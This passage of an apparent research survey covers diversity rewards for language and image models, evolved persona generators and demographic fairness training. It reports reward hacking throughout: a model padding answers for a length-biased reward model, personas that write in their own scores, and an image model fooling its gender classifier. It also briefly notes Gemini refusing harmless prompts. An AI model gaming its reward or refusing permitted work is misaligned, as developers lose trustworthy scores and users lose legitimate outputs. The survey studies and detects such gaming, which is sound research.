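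Training a third model, GLM-4-9B, exposed a weakness in the reward model, which tends to favour long answers. GLM-4-9B began its replies with unnecessary introductions, and its utility score fell from 4.14 before training to about 2.7. Deleting the introductions raised the score only to 3.3, so they account for less than half of the loss. The same model often answered in the wrong language, and the researchers had to increase the penalty for this at least a hundredfold.

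### When rewarding diversity improved quality

Some of these results suggest that a diversity reward can improve individual answers as well as increase variety. Li and colleagues argue this most directly. Their smaller Llama model had a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval after DARLING, compared with 48.7% after GRPO.

However, DARLING also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which improves quality even without a diversity reward. GRPO without the division scored 52.6% on AlpacaEval, so the diversity reward accounts for less than half of the gain. On creative writing prompts, GRPO without the division won 68.1% of comparisons and DARLING 68.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Language models judged both tests. For chat, the evidence that the diversity reward preserved variety is much stronger than the evidence that it improved quality.

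The evidence is stronger for maths, where a program can check the answers and removing the division made almost no difference. DARLING raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on four competition problem sets from 23.4% to 26.9%. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. That share rose most on the hardest set, from 26.7% to 39.2%, which fits the idea that varied attempts help a model find solutions it would otherwise miss.

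DIVER's results are consistent with this. With both of its diversity measures combined, it averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO that already encourages exploration. Hu and colleagues also trained two models without any diversity bonus, one on the more varied groups of attempts and one on the less varied. The model trained on the more varied groups scored 1.8 points higher on maths and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. Since neither model had a bonus to exploit, this supports the view that variety in the training attempts is itself useful.

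On GSM8K, by contrast, DQO left single-attempt accuracy almost unchanged. The model had less to gain from exploring because these problems are easier and it could already solve more than three quarters of them at the first attempt. The effect of DQO also depends on the strength of the bonus, $\alpha$. On the instruction-following task, DQO raised the average quality of a single answer from 5.65 to 5.92 at $\alpha = 1$ but lowered it to 5.42 at $\alpha = 2$, although the best of ten answers was still better than without the bonus (8.69 compared with 8.39). A strong bonus may therefore be a poor choice when the user will read only one answer, even if it helps when they can choose among ten.

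MoDA's largest apparent improvement in quality was in benchmark accuracy, which rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. More than four fifths of that rise came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, on which the original model did unusually badly when it answered without reasoning first. When it could reason, its average accuracy was already 75.8%, and MoDA raised that by only one point. Diversity training may have taught the model to work through multiple-choice questions before answering, which would improve accuracy without showing that varied answers are better. *Forty Shades of Blue* also reports that DARLING, trained with its original recipe, left Qwen3-8B's average almost unchanged at 62.7%.

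Methods that produced more varied attempts were not reliably more accurate, even among correct-answer methods on the same problems. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the exploratory version of GRPO produced more varied attempts than DIVER on all four measures of diversity, including two based on embeddings, but was less accurate both on a single attempt and with eight chances to find the right answer.

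## Searching for populations of personas that cover more ground

Diversity rewards like those in the previous section change a model's parameters. Another approach keeps them fixed and searches for a better program to prompt the model. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried this with simulated people in *Persona Generators*. Their program takes a short description of a situation and writes personas whose opinions about it differ as widely as possible. The search scored programs only on diversity, so it is a good test of whether optimising for diversity produces nonsense.

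### Matching a population or covering its range

Most simulated populations aim for density matching, in which each kind of person appears as often as in real life. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, built more than 160,000 personas from social media posts and had a language model answer a personality questionnaire as each one. They compared the answers with those of a million real people and gave a persona with answers $x$ the weight

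$$w(x) = \frac{\hat{r}_{\text{human}}(x)}{\hat{r}_{\text{persona}}(x)},$$

where each $\hat{r}$ estimates how common such answers are in that group. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights, then sampled most often from those whose answers best matched real respondents'.

The goal of support coverage is to include every kind of person at least once, however rare. (The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero.) Someone testing a product may prefer this, because unusual users often cause the worst failures. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of a mental health chatbot, which has to work for distrustful users with severe symptoms. If one user in 500 is like this, a density-matched sample of 25 personas has only a 5% chance of including one.

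Ordinary simulated users are also too easy to deal with. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages, compared with 19.9% of real users' messages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users start by volunteering everything a customer-service agent needs and never become really frustrated.

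A covering population can't show how common a problem is. If a chatbot fails with 5 of 25 deliberately varied personas, it won't necessarily fail with 20% of its users. Paglieri and colleagues argue that coverage is still the more flexible goal, since a developer can later sample from the covering population to match any distribution. This is true in principle, but it requires data on the real distribution and a lot of personas. Suppose there are nine types of people, with 90% of the public in one type and the rest split equally among the other eight. If 90 personas are spread evenly over the nine types, reweighting them to match the public gives estimates about as precise as those from 12 personas drawn from the real distribution.

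### How the search works

Each candidate program, or persona generator, goes through the same test:

1. **Write a questionnaire.** Gemini 2.5 Pro expands a short description into a detailed context, two or three "diversity axes" and a list of statements to agree or disagree with on a five-point scale. For a survey of elderly villagers in Japan in 2010, the axes were community cohesion, technology adoption and adherence to tradition.
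2. **Outline the population.** The generator receives the context and the axes, but not the statements. It uses a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, to outline 25 people and decide roughly where each one lies on every axis.
3. **Expand the outlines.** Gemma turns each outline into a full persona, working on all of them in parallel.
4. **Collect the answers.** Gemma plays each persona. Before answering, it considers what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the persona is and what such a person would do. The system clears the persona's memory after every question, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.
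5. **Score the population.** Averaging a persona's answers on each axis gives a point in a space of two or three dimensions. Six metrics then measure how well the 25 points fill that space.

The metrics are:

- **Coverage**, the share of the space that lies within a fixed distance of at least one persona. The distance is set so that an ideal, evenly spread population of the same size would cover 99%.
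- **Convex hull volume**, the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains every persona.
- **Average pairwise distance** between personas.
- **Minimum pairwise distance** between personas.
- **Dispersion**, the radius of the largest empty region (lower is better).
- **KL divergence** from an evenly spread population (lower is better).

Using several metrics makes it harder to exploit the weaknesses of any one of them. For example, a few extreme personas can produce a large hull, but they leave a hole in the middle that raises the dispersion. However, nobody knows which combinations of opinions people actually hold on these subjects, so the metrics reward covering every combination of axis scores, including any that no one holds.

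The search used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite program code and keeps the versions that score well. Over 500 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised the generators after seeing some of their personas and the resulting scores. Each new version was tested on 40 questionnaires, with 1,000 personas giving 10,000 answers in total. Another ten questionnaires served as a final test, on topics such as the Salem witch trials and job losses caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2035.

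One of the three starting programs chose positions on the axes with a quasi-random formula, which spaces them evenly, and then asked Gemma to describe a person who fitted each position. After about 100 rounds, only descendants of this program were left. Ordinary code therefore created much of the population's variety, which avoids relying on a language model's own idea of a diverse group. The search also soon replaced life stories built from childhood memories with descriptions of how a person reasons and acts.

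### Results on new questionnaires

On the ten test questionnaires, the best generator reached over 80% coverage with 25 personas. Paglieri and colleagues also compared it with four baselines, using 100 personas per questionnaire. The first, diversity prompting, asks a model directly for varied personas. The second, the Concordia generator, generates formative memories for each person. The third, Nemotron, is a dataset of personas based on US statistics, and the fourth gives the model only a name.

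| Method | Hull volume | Coverage | Dispersion (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved generator | 0.68 | 0.59 | 2.15 | 26.8 | 3.07 |
| Diversity prompting | 0.36 | 0.52 | 2.57 | 20.7 | 2.35 |
| Concordia generator | 0.16 | 0.42 | 2.96 | 27.9 | 1.54 |
| Nemotron personas | 0.08 | 0.31 | 3.05 | 35.6 | 0.90 |
| Name only | 0.04 | 0.23 | 3.32 | 41.2 | 0.74 |

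Coverage is lower than with 25 personas because each persona now has to cover a smaller region. The evolved generator did best on every measure except KL divergence, where diversity prompting did better. Its personas reached further than the baselines' personas but did not fill the space as evenly. The average distance also suggests they tended towards the extremes. If the answers are scored from 1 to 5, evenly spread points would be about 2.65 apart on average with three axes and 2.09 with two, but the evolved personas were 3.07 apart.

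Paglieri and colleagues interpret the rise in hull volume from 0.36 with 25 personas to 0.68 with the larger set as a sign that the extra personas moved into new regions, but a larger sample from the same distribution will usually have a larger hull anyway. They report no error bars because repeating the search would have cost too much. The missing error bars matter little for the gaps in hull volume, which are wide, but they make the narrow gap in KL divergence between the evolved generator and Concordia hard to interpret.

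The test questionnaires covered new subjects but used the same format and metrics as the search. The results show that the generator can handle an unfamiliar subject, but not that a held-out evaluator would find its personas diverse.

### Whether the personas are believable

The score didn't measure realism, so the obvious way to hack it would have been to write incoherent or alien personas. To check for this, Paglieri and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 personas, and the judges rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of them realistic. They also gave the personas the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire with real human answers available for comparison. Of the evolved personas, 98% fell within the bounds of the human data. Their coverage was 62.9%, and their answers diverged less from the real data than those of any baseline.

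This is good evidence that a long search for diversity does not have to produce nonsense. The design of the score probably helped, because a persona can only move along two or three chosen axes, and each axis stops at "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". An incoherent persona would probably give inconsistent answers, which average out near the middle and add little to the spread. When a reward instead measures distance between embeddings, irrelevant text can move an answer far from the others. The result may not carry over to diversity scores without such limits.

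The checks also have gaps. No human participants took part, and the judges were language models, whose standards for a realistic person may be similar to Gemma's. The baselines scored 100% on the bounds test, which is easy to pass because even a persona that answered at random would tend to land near the middle of all five traits, well within the human range. The comparison with the real distribution is more informative, but the Big Five Inventory was one of four examples that Gemini followed when it wrote the questionnaires for the search, so the test was not entirely new.

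Because the memory is cleared after each question, a persona could contradict itself from one answer to the next, and the score would reflect only the average. Gemma also wrote and played all the personas during the search, so the winning descriptions may suit Gemma and work less well with other models.

In the paper's appendices, the sample personas from the best generators state their own scores on the questionnaire they are about to answer. For example, a former electrician called Elias says, "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and "AGI Threat Appraisal" is the name of one of the questionnaire's axes. Gemma can therefore choose many of the answers from the scores alone, whether or not the rest of the description would lead a person to hold those views. One of the standing instructions for rewriting the code was to include opinions related to the axes, "to ensure they are measurable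 by questionnaire".

AlphaEvolve has found much more blatant shortcuts elsewhere. A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a run in which it created a new kind of list and redefined "length". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models, which is relevant here because Gemma's answers determined the score. Writing the axis scores into a persona is milder and may do no harm if the persona's behaviour also matches them.

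### From answers to behaviour

Personas that differ in their questionnaire answers may not differ in their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models personality questionnaires and behavioural tests. Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness on the questionnaire, but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, which is close to chance.

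Paglieri and colleagues tested behaviour in two situations. In one, each persona told a joke to friends. In the other, pairs of personas argued or made peace after a car crash in a ten-step conversation. The researchers embedded the resulting text, measured its similarity to the diversity axes and applied four of the six metrics.

The evolved generators beat the baselines in both situations. The baselines kept repeating the same jokes about skeletons, atoms and a snail in a car dealership, whereas the best evolved generator produced a wider range, including dry and dark humour. After the crash, the baseline personas were polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car, but some of the evolved personas had real arguments.

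Two of the published crash conversations show how different the outcomes could be. In one, a driver threatens legal action and demands the police, while the other driver mocks him by saying he probably collects stamps. In the other, a driver offers help in almost every reply, and eventually water and a biscuit. Both conversations come close to caricature, which a diversity metric cannot penalise.

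The results were also noisier than the questionnaire scores, and diversity of behaviour did not rise steadily during the search. Paglieri and colleagues caution that it is unclear what diversity in open-ended text should mean, and that variety in stated preferences may not correlate strongly with variety in behaviour, especially in long interactions.

### Searching with real conversations

A later project, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), also evolves code that writes personas, but scores whole conversations against real ones. It describes each user by 19 features, such as message length and how often they object to what the agent says. Its coverage score is based on the following error, where $H$ is the set of real users, $F$ the set of simulated ones and $d$ the distance between their features:

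$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \min_{f \in F} d(h, f) + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \min_{h \in H} d(f, h)$$

The first term is large when the personas miss a kind of behaviour that real users show, and the second when they behave in ways that real users don't. The search for Persona Generators did not penalise such behaviour.

Ordinary simulators miss some of what real users do and invent behaviour that real users don't show. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators with a separate measure for each fault. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4, one of the best, scored 0.261 for missing behaviour and 0.265 for invented behaviour. Comparing two groups of real users gave 0.025 on both measures.

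Scoring against real conversations produced convincing simulated customers. In a blind test with shopping conversations, people judged the evolved users to be human 80.4% of the time, real customers 80.0%, and the standard simulator 46.5%. The variety also helped in training. A customer-service agent trained partly on conversations with the evolved users completed 36.4% of its tasks with real people, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with the standard simulator.

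But the search could still score well without matching real behaviour. It rewarded both coverage and a classifier's estimate of how human each conversation seemed. On general chatbot conversations, the evolved users scored 0.990 on this estimate, compared with 0.989 for real users. In a separate comparison of average behaviour, however, they scored only 49.7%, against 81.4% for a held-out group of real users. On how users handle unclear points, they scored 35.2%, down from 45.9% before the search. The classifier had learned to tell real users only from the standard simulator, so it was open to the same kind of exploitation as Gul and colleagues' fixed discriminator.

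## Demographic variety in generated images

Developers of image models want variety in people's appearance, much as the persona searches in the previous section tried to cover a range of opinions. A prompt such as "doctor" doesn't specify race or gender, and models fill them in with little variety. In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) generated 100 images of doctors with Stable Diffusion XL. Only six showed women, and none of the images generated for "engineer" did.

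A demographic target is a diversity objective whose categories the developer specifies in advance. This rules out some ways of gaming objectives based on embedding distance, since irrelevant images don't increase the number of women shown. However, the result depends on a classifier that sorts people into categories and on someone's decision about how often each category should appear.

### Turning appearance into a score

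The usual procedure is to generate many images from prompts that leave appearance open, run a classifier such as FairFace on the faces, and compare each category's share with the target. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use the Fairness Score, which they take from *FairImagen* (2025). For $D$ categories with shares $p_d$ and an even target, it is

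$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d |p_d - 1/D|}{2(1 - 1/D)}.$$

The score $F$ is 1 when all categories have equal shares and 0 when every image falls into one category. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generated images of people in 200 occupations, FairFace labelled 57% of them White, 24% Latino, 10% Asian, 6% Indian and 3% Black. About 41% of the images would have to change category to make the shares equal, compared with 80% if every image were in one category, so $F$ is about 0.49.

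Pooling the images hides differences between prompts. A model that drew every nurse as a woman and every builder as a man would get a perfect gender score if the test had as many nurses as builders. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the gaps between groups for each prompt and then averages them, which would give that model the worst possible score. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tests prompts such as "a successful person" and "a poor person", because a model that is balanced on "a person" can become unbalanced when the prompt adds a description.

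The labels estimate perceived appearance, not how anyone identifies, as *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) points out. Their reliability depends on the categories. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found FairFace and a CLIP-based classifier 95% to 96% accurate on generated faces whose intended race was known. But it used only four races, leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino because classifiers often confuse them with others. Onoda and colleagues used real photographs and five categories, including Latino, and measured 80.5% accuracy for FairFace and 76.7% for their own CLIP-based classifier, which labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. Human judgment is also imperfect. The two people who evaluated images for *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) disagreed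 most about race and age.

The choice of target is a value judgment, which a classifier cannot make. An even split over five racial categories does not match the world's population, and a developer could reasonably aim for the make-up of a country or a profession. Shen and colleagues argue that equality is not always the ideal, so their method lets the user set each group's share. Li and colleagues give the president of the United States as a disputed case, because no woman has held the office but nothing about it requires a man. Any fixed list of categories also leaves people out. For example, none of these targets rewards images of non-binary people.

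### Changing the prompt or the model

The simplest intervention adds a phrase to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". Such phrases have a weak effect and give the developer no control over the share of each gender. In Shen and colleagues' tests on 50 occupations, a phrase of this kind lowered Stable Diffusion's gender bias only from 0.67 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is a single gender. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which examined the objects that models draw for different demographic groups, warns that changing the prompt can narrow the gaps between groups but leave a model repeating new fixed defaults. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) instead steers each image towards a male or female appearance at random, aiming for half of each.

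Shen and colleagues changed the model itself, using what they call a distributional alignment loss. For gender, it works as follows:

1. The model generates 24 images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each shows a man or a woman.
2. The algorithm draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution and assigns them to the images so that the total change is as small as possible. If 20 images look male and the draw contains 12 labels of each kind, the eight that must change are those the classifier was least sure were male.
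3. Averaging over many such draws gives each image a probable target label. The algorithm ignores images whose label is less than 80% certain.
4. The loss is high when the classifier's prediction differs from the target label, and backpropagation carries this signal to the model's parameters.

Two penalties limit the side effects. The first penalises differences in content between each image and the one the original model makes from the same starting noise. It is strongest for images that already have their target label and weakest on faces that have to change. The second penalises generated faces whose embeddings are far from that of the nearest real face in a collection of photographs.

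When Shen and colleagues trained an image model to balance gender and race together, gender bias fell from 0.67 to 0.16 and racial bias from 0.42 to 0.09, while the images matched their prompts as well as before. Training for race alone raised gender bias to 0.74, so reducing one bias can increase another. They also aimed for 75% younger and 25% older people, and 24.8% of the people in the generated images were older. They applied the age target within each gender and race, because a model could otherwise meet all its targets by drawing young white women and old black men.

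Even with the safeguards, they found clear reward hacking when they trained the U-Net, the network that removes the noise. Skin texture got worse, and the model became better at producing faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people would see as the other. Their main results came from training only the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt. The automatic scores did not reflect the U-Net's problems. Gender bias was 0.22 with the U-Net and 0.23 with the text encoder, and the U-Net's images were more similar to the originals (0.90 against 0.77 by CLIP embeddings). That similarity may be part of the problem, since small changes that fool a classifier leave most of the picture intact.

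PopAlign trains the model on comparisons between sets of images. The preferred set comes from prompts that name an identity, such as "Asian male engineer", and the rejected set comes from the plain prompt "engineer". The model learns to produce images like the preferred ones when given only the plain prompt. PopAlign needs a classifier only to discard images that don't show the named identity.

After training, the distance from an even split fell from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race, while image quality stayed similar. People who compared sets of five images generally judged the trained model fairer. When a prompt named a race and gender, the trained model drew both correctly 98.0% of the time, compared with 99.8% before training.

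However, PopAlign copies whatever the model generates when a prompt names an identity. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) found that images of ethnic groups often relied on headscarves, beards and traditional clothing. A model could therefore depict more groups but still depict each one stereotypically.

### The best image in each category

Reinforcement learning can use a demographic target too, if the algorithm can divide the credit among the images in a group. Fair-GRPO, the training method in *HoloFair*, does this by counting the images in each category. If 12 of 16 images show men, each of those images gets a reward of $\ln(4/12)$, or about −1.1, and each image of a woman gets +1.1. But an image that the classifier scores as 45% Indian and 55% White counts only as White, and a category with no images produces no reward.

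Onoda and colleagues' method, MultiMaxPO, keeps the classifier's score for every category. Let $r_d(x)$ be the score of image $x$ for category $d$. A set of $k$ images earns

$$G = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_{i \le k} r_d(x_i).$$

Taking the best image for each category before summing over categories lets different images contribute to the reward for different categories. If the sum came first, every image would get the same reward, because each image's scores add up to 1.

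To see why this favours an even spread, suppose that every image belongs clearly to one category, so each score is 0 or 1. The maximum for category $d$ is then 1 if at least one image shows it. If the model draws category $d$ with probability $q_d$, the chance that all $k$ images miss it is $(1-q_d)^k$, and the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right].$$

This is the expected number of categories that appear. It increases with $q_d$ at the rate $k(1-q_d)^{k-1}$. When $k$ is above 1, this rate is larger for rarer categories, so moving probability from a common category to a rarer one increases the reward until all the shares are equal. When $k = 1$, the reward is 1 whatever the shares.

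If five images are drawn from five categories with shares of 80%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the common category is almost certain to appear, but each rare one has a 22.6% chance. The expected number of categories that appear is $0.9997 + 4 \times 0.2262$, or 1.90. With equal shares, each category has a 67.2% chance, and the expected number is 3.36. Starting from the uneven shares, a small increase in a rare category's share raises the expected number about 500 times as much as the same increase in the common category's share.

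In training, only the image that scores highest for a category gets credit for it, equal to its margin over the next-best image. If one image scores 0.8 for "Indian" and the next best scores 0.3, the first gets 0.5. The model generates 16 images per prompt, and the algorithm averages these margins over many smaller sets of those images.

Onoda and colleagues trained two image models on neutral prompts about "a person" and tested them on prompts about occupations. The reward came from the CLIP-based classifier. The other two evaluators, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and FairFace, were not used in training. The table gives Fairness Scores and includes a version of Fair-GRPO's counting reward for comparison.

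| Model and categories | Training | CLIP (used as reward) | Qwen2.5-VL | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, five races | None | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| | Counting | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| | MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, race and gender | None | 0.487 | 0.424 | 0.530 |
| | Counting | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.592 |
| | MultiMaxPO | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.746 |
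| FLUX.1-dev, five races | None | 0.331 | 0.117 | 0.387 |
| | Counting | 0.397 | 0.198 | 0.474 |
| | MultiMaxPO | 0.473 | 0.287 | 0.581 |
| FLUX.1-dev, race and gender | None | 0.405 | 0.247 | 0.416 |
| | Counting | 0.442 | 0.327 | 0.473 |
| | MultiMaxPO | 0.472 | 0.371 | 0.523 |

MultiMaxPO did best in every comparison, raising the Fairness Score by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion and by 0.07 to 0.19 on FLUX, which trained on an eighth as many images. Scores for image quality and fit to the prompt held up, whereas they fell in the collapse that preference rewards caused. The Fairness Score for racial categories on Stable Diffusion also rose from 0.284 to 0.695 on images that all three evaluators labelled the same way, so doubtful labels do not explain the gain.

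The results for single occupations are much weaker. In 16 images of one occupation, FairFace detected an average of 3.7 of the five racial categories, up from 3.3 before training. If every occupation had the same mix as the pooled images, the average would be about 4.6. Part of the pooled improvement must therefore come from different occupations being skewed towards different groups. All five categories appeared for 19% of occupations, up from 9%, but the figure would be 86% if the model generated each category equally often.

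The choice of training prompts also matters. FLUX drew 91% women on neutral prompts, so training for gender balance pushed it towards drawing more men. It already drew 65% men on the occupation prompts, and MultiMaxPO left that figure unchanged, but training on other occupations improved the balance.

### Recognisable faces and stereotyped ones

The derivation above treated each score as 0 or 1, but the real scores are continuous, so the reward can rise even when coverage doesn't. Suppose a set of five images covers all five categories. If the best score in each category is 0.6, the reward is 3.0. If the best scores are 0.9, it is 4.5. A model that already draws every group can therefore increase its reward by making each group easier to recognise, which is how attribute classifiers encourage exaggeration.

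This classifier identifies groups by comparing each image with descriptions such as "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person" and "a photo of a light-skinned European person", so its results depend partly on their wording. It scores the whole image, not just the face, because face detectors often fail on the rough images made during training. Clothing and background can therefore affect the reward, and an image of an Indian accountant in a grey suit might score lower than one in traditional dress.

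This is an inference from how the reward works, and Onoda and colleagues' experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. Their robustness tests cover prompt wording, agreement between the evaluators and the strength of the KL penalty. None measures clothing, skin tone or background within a category, and no people judged the images.

The reported results point in different directions. The FairFace score, which is based only on a crop around the face, also rose, so costumes and backgrounds cannot explain the whole gain. But the faces themselves could have become more stereotyped. Agreement between pairs of evaluators on race rose from 0.37–0.45 to 0.49–0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. More typical-looking faces would raise this statistic, but a more even mix of groups can also raise it.

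Larger sets also lead to some over-specialisation to the scorer. When the set size $k$ rose from 5 to 13, the CLIP classifier's score rose from 0.664 to 0.703, while FairFace's fell from 0.773 to 0.759 and Qwen's from 0.642 to 0.629. These small declines are within the usual variation between runs, so it is safer to say that the real gain had stopped than that it had reversed.

A direct test would compare the images of each group before and after training, and compare them with photographs of real people. It should also measure variety within groups, since a model that generated the same five faces for every prompt would get a perfect Fairness Score. *Debias Anything* (2026) partly does this by using the Vendi score to compare the variety of images from different methods at the same level of demographic balance.

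### When the request fixes who should appear

An even target suits prompts that leave appearance open, but Google's Gemini app ran into trouble with prompts that specify or imply it. In February 2024, Google launched a feature in the app that generated images of people, then paused it about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Developers had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts that named a race or a historical setting. Separately, the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

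*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) lists racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes among the results of overcorrection. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a newer model, first for paying users and in English.

Google's account does not support calling this reward hacking. Raghavan does not describe how the tuning worked or mention any score that rose while the images got worse. By his account, the feature did what it was tuned to do, and the mistake was applying a diversity aim to requests that already specified who should appear.

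*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of error with a benchmark called DoFaiR. Each of its 756 entries names a group of participants in a historical event and the races or genders the group included. GPT-4o labelled these from Wikipedia passages, and two people checked a sample and found about 93% of the labels correct. The image model draws the participants, and FairFace labels the race or gender of each face. Accuracy is the share of possible categories that the image correctly includes or leaves out. Divergence is the number of categories shown minus the true number, as a share of all possible categories. If everyone at an event was White and the image shows three of FairFace's seven races, the divergence is 2/7, or 29%.

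On average, adding a phrase that asked for diversity raised divergence by 181.66% and cut factual accuracy by 11.03%. The first figure makes the effect look larger than it is because it averages four relative increases for DALL-E 3: about 50% and 63% for race, and over 300% in both gender tests, where divergence started at only 5.2%. (The published gender results for one phrase are identical for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error, but the other phrase gives almost the same increase.) When the phrase made images more diverse, they also became less factual in 63.8% of cases for race and 68.1% for gender.

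The remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, uses a language model to identify who took part and add this information to the prompt. The information comes from either the model's own knowledge or passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows DALL-E 3's results, averaged over the two diversity phrases that Wan and colleagues tried.

| Prompt | Race: accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: accuracy | Gender: divergence |
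|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Diversity phrase | 56.5% | 29.7% | 70.7% | 21.2% |
| + "Think step by step" | 63.9% | 22.3% | 70.9% | 22.5% |
| + language model's own knowledge | 63.5% | 24.1% | 79.2% | 7.1% |
| + retrieved facts | 69.0% | 14.7% | 78.4% | 4.7% |

Retrieved facts restored the lost accuracy, and for race they made the images more accurate than they had been without the diversity phrase. The method had an advantage, though, because it searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that Wan and colleagues had used to label the benchmark. In the first row, DALL-E 3 got more than a third of the racial categories wrong even without the diversity phrase, although FairFace may have misclassified some of the images.

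Friedrich and colleagues later tested both kinds of failure together. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 20 prompts that don't specify appearance, such as "farmer", and 40 that they classed as implying a particular gender or race, such as "pope" and "samurai". Precision falls when a model shows groups that the prompt rules out, and recall falls when it omits groups that the prompt allows. Most of the nine models had high precision and low recall, so too little variety was still the more common fault. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but more often changed attributes that the prompt specified or implied.

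The best method had a language model decide which attributes each prompt left open and then add specific values for them to the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this beat the unmodified model, Firefly and random steering on both precision and recall. The test is small, and some of its labels are hard to defend, such as the labelling of "olympic medal winner" as a prompt with a fixed race.

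## Detecting that a score has been gamed

A developer who watches only the optimised score can't tell gaming from progress, because the score rises in both cases. Other measurements can separate the two. This table lists four checks from least to most resource-intensive. A program can repeat the first throughout training.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the trained score against held-out evaluators | The point in training where gains stop being real | Faults that the evaluators share with the reward |
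| Measure attributes nobody asked for | Side effects, such as a change in lighting | Any attribute that is not on the list |
| Compare the spread of outputs with real data | Mode collapse and caricature | Copied examples and faults in a few outputs |
| Have people inspect the highest-scoring outputs | Tricks that no measure anticipated | Small shifts across many outputs, and hidden signals |

### Plotting the trained score against held-out evaluators

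At regular intervals, the developer saves a copy of the model and generates outputs for a fixed set of prompts not used in training. The training reward and several held-out evaluators then score the same outputs. The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising after the other scores start to fall, as happened in He and colleagues' text-rendering experiment.

A small drop in a score is much weaker evidence of gaming than a large one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, estimated how much a score out of 100 varies when the same model generates a new set of images. With one image for each of 400 prompts, the standard deviation was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt halved these figures. Scores can also fluctuate during training. Hall, Mañas and colleagues (2024), in *EvalGIM*, found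 that an image model's fit to the prompt rose steadily and then levelled off as it trained, while its realism and diversity scores went up and down. A lasting decline on several evaluators is therefore better evidence of gaming than a low score at one checkpoint.

Even a clear disagreement between scores does not prove that the images got worse. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that searches for a better image without training the model. It breaks the prompt into separate requirements, checks each one with tools such as an object detector, and edits or redraws the image until every requirement passes or the budget runs out. On the 200 DrawBench prompts, it raised VQAScore, the probability a vision-language model gives to "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt, from 0.856 to 0.896. But two predictors of human preference fell, ImageReward from 1.21 to 1.04 and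 HPS-v3 from 11.01 to 10.61.

In a blind study using the same prompts, people saw no significant difference in quality or fit to the prompt between EPIC's images and those of four other methods. Their judgments confirmed neither the gain nor the loss in the automatic scores, but with only about 200 image pairs per comparison, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

### Evaluators with the same blind spot

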